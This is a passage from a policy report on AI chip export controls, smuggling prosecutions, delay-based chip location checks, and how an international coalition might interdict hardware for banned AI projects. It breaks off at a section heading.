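The American rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the chip in most of the smuggling cases journalists reported in 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since late 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and servers containing them, have needed a licence for certain destinations. Some weaker chips need one too.

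Those destinations include China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, as well as some countries not under embargo, such as Vietnam and several Gulf states. A company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. Most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia don't need one, which explains much about the routes smugglers choose.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses for chip exports to nearly the whole world, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. A draft replacement would have required American approval for chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Fudan University says licensing decisions would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. The Commerce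 Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. In June it said it had closed a possible loophole for sending chips through third countries to embargoed ones, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

For China itself, officials used to refuse licences by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip first, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for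 screening its own customers.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will refuse applications to re-export the same chips to China from other countries. An H200 could therefore be legal on a flight to Shanghai from California but illegal on one from Kuala Lumpur. A customs officer who recognises the chip still has to check whether that shipment has a licence.

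In practice, the legal trade has been erratic. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies. But by December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence. It still earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from less advanced chips for China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, still exceed the limits for the easier review.

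Congress may soon tighten the rules. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

### The machines, and what other governments do

Chipmaking equipment has its own controls. American companies need licences to send many of the more advanced machines to China, and Americans need permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. But only a Dutch company, ASML, makes the most important machines, which use extreme ultraviolet lithography to print the finest patterns on silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron also make equipment that is hard to replace.

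The table gives the main rules that six other governments had in place by the end of 2025.

| Place | Part in the trade | Its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No licences for extreme ultraviolet machines for China; licences needed for the better machines of the previous generation |
| Japan | Machines for etching, coating and cleaning silicon | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
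| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | Ordinary dual-use controls, with nothing comparable aimed at AI chips for China |
| Taiwan | Making AI chips and assembling servers | Ordinary dual-use controls; since June 2025, permits for sales to the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC |
| Singapore | Trading and transshipment | No general duty to enforce American controls, but false declarations are a crime |
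| Malaysia | Data centres and transshipment | Since July 2025, a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting, transshipping or transiting American AI chips |

Dutch and Japanese controls come closest to the American rules, but only for chipmaking equipment. The United States fills some of the gaps by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so it can regulate even an Nvidia chip that has never left Asia. American prosecutors can bring cases on that basis, but it doesn't give Malaysian customs officers the power to open a crate. Malaysia's own permit rule does, and it also covers goods in transit. It may be the most useful rule in the table for interdiction, if Malaysian officials enforce it.

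Singapore's approach resembles the "broken tail-light" method of stopping ships. In early 2025 its police arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors charged them with fraud for misstating where the servers were going, a charge that did not require a rule against selling AI chips to China.

The MATCH Act, another of the three bills, would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist anything stronger.

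### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. On that estimate, smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

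The two researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips with a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases and allows for doubts about whether the reports were true. Six news outlets had described large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several resellers could be advertising the same chips, for instance, and some may have had none.

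Elsewhere the paper says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is a stronger claim than its model supports. In October 2023, the same two researchers had forecast an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their median rose more than tenfold in under two years, mostly because journalists found more cases, so it could easily change again with further press coverage.

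Court cases since then suggest that the bottom of the range is too low. American prosecutors allege that one scheme sent $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks of 2025. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the reported order for 2,400 chips, that is about 10,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if the servers held newer, more expensive models. If one group could move that many in a few weeks of 2025, it seems unlikely that all smugglers together moved no more than that in the whole of 2024.

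Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the total for four American cases from November 2025 to October 2026 at about $974 million. The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, which would be worth about $3.2 billion at the lowest price in the court papers and $7 billion at $50,000 each. The goods in the four cases, which span more than one year, equal between 14% and 30% of that value. Most of them had apparently reached China before anyone was arrested, so this percentage is not an interception rate.

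Prices also suggest that smugglers were losing very little to seizures, though the evidence is thin. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If officials had been catching one shipment in five, smugglers would have needed to charge about 25% more just to replace what they lost.

### Three prosecutions

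**Operation Gatekeeper.** Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a company near Houston. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million to pay for them came by wire from China. Court papers that The Wire China examined describe one order of 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 per chip. In January 2025, Hsu received $1.5 million from a company called Fortune Global, and two days later he paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on the order.

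In a related part of the case, prosecutors allege that workers at several American warehouses removed Nvidia's labels, replaced them with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips as generic computer parts. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors charged two other men, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. That total is about a third of the value of the chips in Hsu's scheme, but it includes the cash, so the seized products alone were worth a smaller share.

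In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but Dennis identifies it as Supermicro. According to the indictment, the men got a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

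The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The announcement gives a figure for servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there, though news reports sometimes say that all of the servers did.

To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. In December 2026, a new indictment added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and tied part of the scheme to the company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The charges are still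 allegations.

**The Los Angeles route.** Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026 after an FBI investigation. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. Dennis says the servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, and that $176 million of the money moved by wire. This case also has no verdict yet.

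Smaller cases are similar. A group in Tampa, Florida, used a company whose name suggested an estate agency to send 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, through Malaysia and Thailand. Authorities stopped a further 50 H200s. Freifeld reported for Reuters that a California company bought more than 200 H100s by declaring that the users were in Singapore and Japan.

Neither the Gatekeeper announcement nor the one about the dummy servers mentions a foreign customs service stopping a shipment. American investigators handled both cases, partly while Americans still held the goods and partly after the chips were gone.

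Penalties so far may not deter many people. A Chinese national was sentenced to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*), whereas Sihai Cheng got nine years for sending pressure gauges to Iran. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS also had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double its annual budget for enforcing export controls.

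### Chips, servers and lithography machines as cargo

An H100 sold as a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram and is worth more than $20,000. A server with eight of the chips weighs about 130 kilograms. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in a year as bare cards, the cards would weigh about 170 tonnes before packing, less than two full loads for a large cargo plane. In servers, the same number of chips would weigh nearly 2,300 tonnes and fill about 23 planes. Either amount would be easy to hide in the ordinary trade in electronics, and the chips are valuable enough that smugglers don't need to save money by sending them by sea.

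Navies can do little to stop chips sent by air, which can go from a warehouse in Malaysia to one in China within a day.

Servers are better targets for interdiction than chips because they are bulky and have serial numbers, and a buyer who orders several thousand ought to be able to show a building with enough electricity to run them. Nvidia sells its newest chips, called Blackwell, in racks of 72 that weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling, so they are hard to relabel as tea or toys, as some smugglers have done with chips. But smugglers can take servers apart, and Hsu's order was for boards rather than complete machines.

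Seizing a single shipment of chips also wouldn't stop a project, as seizing centrifuge parts might. A weapons programme may be unable to continue without one particular valve, but a company that orders 10,000 chips and loses 1,000 can still train a model on the other 9,000, only more slowly. Seizures therefore reduce a project's computing power roughly in proportion to the share of chips seized.

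Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in dozens of containers. The company sold 44 in 2024 and knows every customer. Its engineers spend months installing each machine and then maintain it with parts that only ASML and its suppliers can provide. A front company could hardly order one for a secret buyer, because ASML's engineers would have to install it at the buyer's factory. Control of these machines therefore depends almost entirely on the licensing office in The Hague, and customs patrols add very little.

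That is less true of spare parts and of older lithography machines, which have a second-hand market. A lens or light source for a machine already in China can travel in a crate like any other dual-use cargo. If governments did cut off servicing, smuggling would probably shift towards parts, and port inspections would matter more.

### What never passes through a port

A Chinese company can use AI chips without bringing them to China. For example, it can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and get a trained model back. The chips may have arrived with accurate paperwork and may never move again. In that case, no shipment is ever suspect, so there is nothing to interdict, however good the intelligence.

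In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict it. The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the American government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to prevent such rentals, and the AI Overwatch Act also addresses them.

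A data centre's owner can cut off a customer's rented access to AI chips within minutes, whereas a smuggled chip is gone for good. The host government needs a law requiring the owner to do so. The owner also needs to know who the customer really is, since front companies can rent computers as easily as they can buy them.

Interdiction also can't stop chips that are both made and used in China. Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC makes there, and these can go from factory to data centre without crossing a border. Chinese developers have preferred foreign chips so far. Of 22 notable AI models that Grunewald and Fist counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. But the more successfully other governments block imports, the more a Chinese company will pay for a domestic chip. Those governments can limit the domestic supply mainly through controls on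 chipmaking equipment, which work slowly because they don't affect what existing factories can already make.

### Checking where a chip is

For chips that have been exported legally, some American lawmakers want to know where they end up. The Chip Security Act, the third bill attached to the defence bill, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this, because users can fake the signals and data-centre walls block them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes an alternative that measures delay:

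1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers using a secret key built into it, which proves that the answer comes from that chip.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending the message and receiving the answer.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark *t* milliseconds after the landmark sends a signal, the chip can be at most 150*t* kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. For example, a chip that should be in Singapore and answers a landmark there in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

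Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply but can't speed it up. A delay makes it look as if the chip could be farther away, perhaps anywhere in the world, which regulators would find suspicious. To fake a nearby location, someone would have to extract the secret key from the chip and put it in a device close to the landmark. This is hard to do without specialised tools, though a government might have them.

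Fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. Signals in internet cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, and the cables rarely run straight, so the landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips. Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips by updating their built-in software, according to James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

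The method usually gives warning too late to intercept a shipment, because a boxed chip has no power and cannot respond. It can still help investigators learn that a particular batch has gone missing, and they can use the serial numbers to trace the exporter and the buyer. Such checks would also have exposed the warehouse of dummy servers, which would have lacked the real chips' secret keys even with genuine labels moved onto them using a hair dryer.

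Silence is harder to interpret, because a smuggler can keep a chip from answering, but honest owners also switch chips off, store them or run them in networks without an internet connection. As an invented example, suppose a million chips are abroad, 1% have been smuggled, and 2% of the others are silent in any month for innocent reasons. If all the smuggled chips were silent, they would make up 10,000 of nearly 30,000 silent chips, so about two alarms in three would be false. Investigators could do much better by looking for whole batches that went silent together, but they would still need people to visit the sites, and BIS has very few.

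The industry has objected mainly that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for American audits. This announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to take very seriously, at least for cooperative customers.

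Privacy is a more lasting concern. Critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal to build government access into encrypted communications. The comparison seems unfair to checks that measure delay, which reveal only a chip's rough location and nothing about what it is computing. Foreign buyers may still worry, because they would have to trust that an American software update does only what Washington says it does. The industry also worries about losing sales to Chinese rivals. Supporters answer that Washington might approve more exports to risky places if it could check on the chips afterwards. Three companies that develop location technology made that argument to Congress in June.

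The Chip Security Act might not lead to delay-based checks. Rehman (2026), a blogger, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead, and would have up to a year to impose any requirement. If owners can predict an inspection, they have time to prepare the warehouse for it.

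## Applying the model to shipments for prohibited AI projects

American chip controls depend on the buyer and the destination. A coalition that banned certain AI projects would also have to specify those projects and keep hardware away from them. Researchers have published several plans for doing this, and three of the best developed take their precedents from nuclear treaties and export-control groups rather than from the PSI.

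### Plans for withholding chips

The fullest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations in AI training. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many operations to train.

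Under Article VI of the draft, members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders unless the coalition's technical body authorised the sale, and it would normally refuse. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but equipment sales between them would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment because chips go out of date within a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then left could keep making new ones. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and let inspectors watch the move.

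All of this is export control. The draft mentions interdiction only in Article XII, which lists "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" next to cyber sabotage and military strikes. (A covered cluster is any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.) Except in an emergency, members should try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using any of these. So the draft has rules for selling chips and for using force, but no procedure for the case that the PSI handles most often, in which one government asks another to hold a suspect container.

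In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. They would start with a chip register, which at first would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield names eight comparable arrangements, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, but not the PSI.

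In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, rather than relying on a general ban. They would keep chips from rogue actors by requiring licences, checking end users and having chips report their location, and they hope China would safeguard its chips too. Their discussion of export controls also cites the two supplier groups but not the PSI.

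Other plans are similar. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that members of an AI treaty deny high-end hardware to outsiders and give technical help to those who join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips could have built-in mechanisms to verify how their owners use them. A coalition could then conditionally export some chips to risky places, so fewer honest buyers would have a reason to turn to smugglers.

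Explicit proposals for a PSI for chips are hard to find, although National Institute Press set out in 2009 to judge whether the PSI could serve as a model for cooperation in other fields. The AI plans probably omit the idea because they focus on a few manufacturers, which governments can regulate directly. But every plan that withholds chips creates a reason to smuggle them, so it also needs a way to catch smugglers.

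### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to an existing coalition on AI hardware is Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. It had seven signatories in December 2025 (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and 25 by August 2026, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), a Washington think tank. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the next to join (Hudson Institute, 2026), followed by India (New Kerala, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration*). The EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

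Pax Silica's members have not agreed to ban anything. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that signed it could still support a ban on one extreme kind of project, but that would be a shift in its policy.

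Pax Silica could still be useful to a later coalition, because its officials are getting to know one another and the supply chain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported a planned "Pax Pass" for AI cargo passing through Panama. If the pass works like the trusted-trader schemes that many customs services run, it would let officers clear known shippers quickly and spend their time on the others.

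No agreement in force defines a prohibited AI project. A coalition would have to write the definition itself.

### Choosing a target and a list of goods

The PSI's founders were able to leave "proliferation concern" undefined because most governments already agreed that North Korea should not have nuclear weapons, a view supported by treaties and UN resolutions. There is no comparable taboo against training large AI models, which companies in several countries openly build and sell to the public. An AI coalition that was equally vague about its target would appear to be singling out a commercial rival.

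A limit on computing power is precise, but customs officers can't check it by inspecting a shipment. A crate of H100s looks the same whether the buyer wants to forecast the weather or train a banned model, and the buyer may not have decided yet. The draft treaty avoids this problem by controlling the transfer itself, so sending any chip to a non-member without authorisation would break the rules, whatever the chip is for. Officers would no longer have to prove the purpose of dual-use goods, which has been the main difficulty with Iran. They could treat the chips more like North Korean coal, which is banned whatever its use.

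Because of this simplicity, a university or hospital in a non-member country would also find it hard to buy the chips, although the draft would still let outsiders rent monitored ones inside the coalition. The restriction is meant to encourage countries to join, but it would also give honest buyers a grievance, and some of them would go to the black market.

The list of goods would be short. Belfield estimates that advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Scher and colleagues note that engineers can currently recognise AI chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory. But a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just under any published limit. After the first American controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips that the Commerce Department judged to have "nearly comparable AI model training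 capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

The draft treaty closes that gap by covering far more chips. Members would need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, even if it had nothing to do with AI. That technology is more than a decade old and is used in many ordinary electronic products. Inspectors would no longer have to argue about what counts as an AI chip, but they would have to check vastly more cargo, almost all of it harmless. A PSI-style group would probably do better with the shorter list, as long as it could update the list quickly.

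### Finding the shipment

Spies discovered the centrifuge parts on the BBC China by infiltrating a secret network. An AI coalition could learn a good deal from manufacturers' records, because large, legitimate companies make nearly every advanced chip. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that governments could already track shipments through manufacturers and distributors without new technology. They rate secure location tracking inside the chip as far from ready. That looks pessimistic for ordinary customers now that Nvidia requires some of them to use tracking software, but it may be fair where a government is trying to defeat the tracking.

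Looking for chips also makes more sense than looking only for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Such sites would be harder to spot than one enormous building, but their chips would still have to come from the same few factories.

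Good records don't help if the manufacturer is mistaken about who its customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, TSMC supplied the chips believing they were for someone else, and customs officers could have checked the shipment against its papers and found nothing wrong. A register of chips would have recorded the front company as the owner. The best chance of stopping such a sale is before the manufacturer accepts the order.

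CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting past customs, leaving port, and transshipment. Officials can seize chips at the last three stages, but only if they noticed something at the first. The PSI's practice of sharing information between two or three governments would suit this problem quite well. The buyer might be a company in Singapore, the money might come through a bank in Hong Kong, and the servers might be in a warehouse in Malaysia, so no single government would see the whole deal.

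### Finding a legal ground

No UN resolution mentions AI chips, so a seizure would have to rely on the export law of whichever state had the cargo in its port or airport. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that American officials have always presented the PSI as a way to enforce export controls better, so relying on export law would not be a large departure from it.

Malaysia could stop a shipment under its permit rule for American AI chips in transit, and Singapore could prosecute a false declaration. Officers in a country with neither kind of rule would have to let the chips go, so writing model laws may be the most valuable PSI practice for the members to copy. The laws should cover transit and transshipment, and make it an offence to move an unregistered chip.

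A treaty could add powers at sea if members consented in advance to searches of their ships. This would be worth doing for servers and machinery but would catch few chips, since they usually travel by air. The law is more helpful for air shipments, because Article 35 of the Chicago Convention lets a state ban almost any cargo from its airspace for reasons of public order and safety, provided that it applies the same rule to its own airlines. A state could use this to forbid unlicensed AI chips on flights over its territory, but to seize chips from a plane passing through, it would still have to persuade the pilot to land.

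The draft treaty makes a bolder legal claim in Article XII, which invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. Members would agree not to treat one another's measures as aggression. But members would most want to seize cargoes belonging to countries outside the treaty, which would not have agreed to any of this. Even a government that accepted the danger of superintelligence could object that a shipment of chips, like one of centrifuge parts, is too far from being a finished threat to justify self-defence.

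### Comparing the supply chain with the PSI list

The Proliferation Security Initiative's official list of endorsing states includes most of the places that matter to the AI hardware trade, but has serious gaps.

| Place | Part in the trade | Endorses the PSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Yes |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for those machines | Yes |
| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes |
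| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Trading, transshipment, data centres | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Data centres, transshipment | Yes |
| Thailand, Vietnam | Electronics assembly, transshipment | Yes |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips, many servers | No |
| Mexico | Server assembly | No |
| India, Indonesia | Growing data-centre markets | No |
| China | Large buyer, with its own chip industry | No |

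The PSI's principles don't cover AI chips, so its members would need a new statement, and some would refuse to sign it. The PSI's membership list only shows which governments have accepted its approach to interdicting shipments together.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the most important absence from the list. It has helped with interdictions anyway, so the obstacle is its diplomatic status more than its willingness. Pax Silica dealt with this by inviting Taiwan to its first summit as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by its principles, and international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. A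 similar arrangement could cover its chip factories, if Beijing would tolerate it.

India has stayed out of the PSI for more than twenty years, yet it joined Pax Silica within a few months of its launch. It may object less to American leadership than to a group whose purpose is stopping ships, or it may have more to gain from investment in chips. Either way, a coalition that offered its members access to hardware might recruit governments that the PSI could not.

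Belfield thinks that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough for a chip coalition, because they control the essential steps in making advanced chips. Those five could control the first sale, but they have no authority over a chip once it is with a trading company in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur, and smugglers will look for the port with the weakest controls. The coalition would also need the trading hubs, which have more to lose by joining.

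### Paying for it

Storing a few crates of chips costs little, but seizing the wrong ones could be expensive because chips lose value quickly. Suppose customs officers hold $100 million worth of servers for three months before deciding that the buyer was honest. If such servers lose 30% of their value in a year, the owner loses about $8.5 million and will probably want compensation. A port agency that had to pay it alone would be as reluctant to look for chips as many port agencies already are to look for weapons goods.

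An AI coalition could cover the costs of interdiction more easily than the PSI can, because it could charge a fee on legal chip sales, which are enormous and pass through a few companies. Governments can't do the same with centrifuge parts. A fee of 0.1% on an assumed $200 billion of yearly chip sales would raise $200 million. That could pay for inspectors, scanners and compensation for honest mistakes in ports that have little money of their own. The sellers would pass much of the fee on to their customers, who would hardly notice it.

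The draft treaty would charge the coalition's regular budget to the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. This would avoid much free-riding, because the two states with the most at stake would pay. The treaty doesn't specify who would compensate a port state for a mistaken seizure or for trade it lost by helping.

### What seizures would do to a project

Suppose a banned project wants 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. Without any seizures, they cost $4 billion. If officials intercept half of what the project orders, it has to buy 200,000 chips for $8 billion to end up with 100,000. At an interception rate of 90%, it would have to buy a million chips for $40 billion.

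Doubling the chip bill stops only a project that could have raised $4 billion but can't raise $8 billion. A small company or a criminal group couldn't have paid for the chips anyway, and a rich state that thinks superintelligence will decide its future could probably pay twice. The extra cost might matter to some large companies and middle-sized states. But the total cost of their projects would less than double, because seizures don't raise the price of buildings, electricity or staff.

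A high interception rate could stop a project by leaving it without sellers, even if it still had money. A million chips is about seven times the median estimate of what smugglers took into China in 2024. Orders on that scale would be hard to hide from a handful of sellers, particularly if they kept a register.

A project that can't buy more chips could still train the same model on the 50,000 that arrive, in roughly twice the time. The extra few months matter if the project is racing someone, but may matter much less if everyone else has stopped.

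Small shipments are a worse problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, and that 100 could reach it in about four months. A hundred H100s fit in 13 servers, weigh less than two tonnes and would cost $4 million at the price assumed here. No customs service could be confident of catching every shipment of that size. Interdiction might keep a prohibited project from growing very large, but it couldn't enforce the limit by itself, so the draft also requires members to find existing chips and put them in monitored buildings.

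Seizing one piece of machinery can do far more. Suppose the project gets its chips from its own factory, which makes 10,000 a month but has stopped because a part failed. If officials seize the replacement and the owner needs ten months to find another, the project loses 100,000 chips, as many as it wanted to buy in the first example.

Real factories have several machines of each kind and keep spares, so one seizure would seldom stop all production. Such factories also take years to build, and cutting off new machines would not affect chips the project already has. Still, the comparison supports the draft treaty's decision to be stricter about equipment. Barnett and colleagues consider an even simpler option, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Rival states could check compliance fairly easily because only dozens of highly advanced factories exist and they are hard to hide. A pause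 would leave no new AI chips to smuggle, but it would also cut off the supply to hospitals, banks and all other users.

### A coalition aimed at China

An American-led coalition against Chinese AI projects is the version closest to present policy. It could begin with the existing export controls and the members of Pax Silica. Interdiction would also be hardest in this version, because China has a large economy, a chip industry, nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

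Chinese officials would say that the Americans were presenting a trade war as a safety measure, and many other governments would agree. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* already describes American export controls as an effort to undermine China's ability to make advanced chips. The accusation would be hard to rebut if American companies continued the kind of project that the coalition had banned in China. A Malaysian official might also ask why Malaysia should offend Beijing by seizing H200s that an American company could have got a licence to sell in China.

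Belfield answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that the present controls exclude China whatever it does, while a Secure Chips Agreement would let it back in if it accepted verified safety rules. This is a good answer, but it depends on the coalition's members following the same rules themselves and selling to China if it complied. An American government that wanted above all to stay ahead would find it very hard to allow those sales.

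China could also retaliate against states that stop shipments. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need, and it is a leading trading partner of Singapore and Malaysia. A small state could lose more by holding one shipment of servers than the United States would offer it in return. The coalition could promise to share such losses. It could also keep seizures quiet and make them in port under local law, since a customs dispute over a false invoice gives China less reason to respond than American marines boarding a Chinese ship would. But quiet seizures may fail to deter other smugglers, and China would still know which state had seized the chips.

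Seizures would also push Chinese companies towards chips made in China. Belfield wrote in 2024 that full independence was "years if not decades away", which was a fair reply at the time but grows weaker every year that Chinese factories improve. The better response is to concentrate on chipmaking equipment and spare parts, if the Dutch and Japanese governments are willing to give up the sales.

A coalition of this kind might therefore raise the cost of a Chinese project and delay it. It is very unlikely to stop a project that the Chinese government is determined to finish, and it could make Beijing less willing to agree to a mutual ban later. The delay would be most useful if the coalition used the time to negotiate.

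### An agreement that includes China

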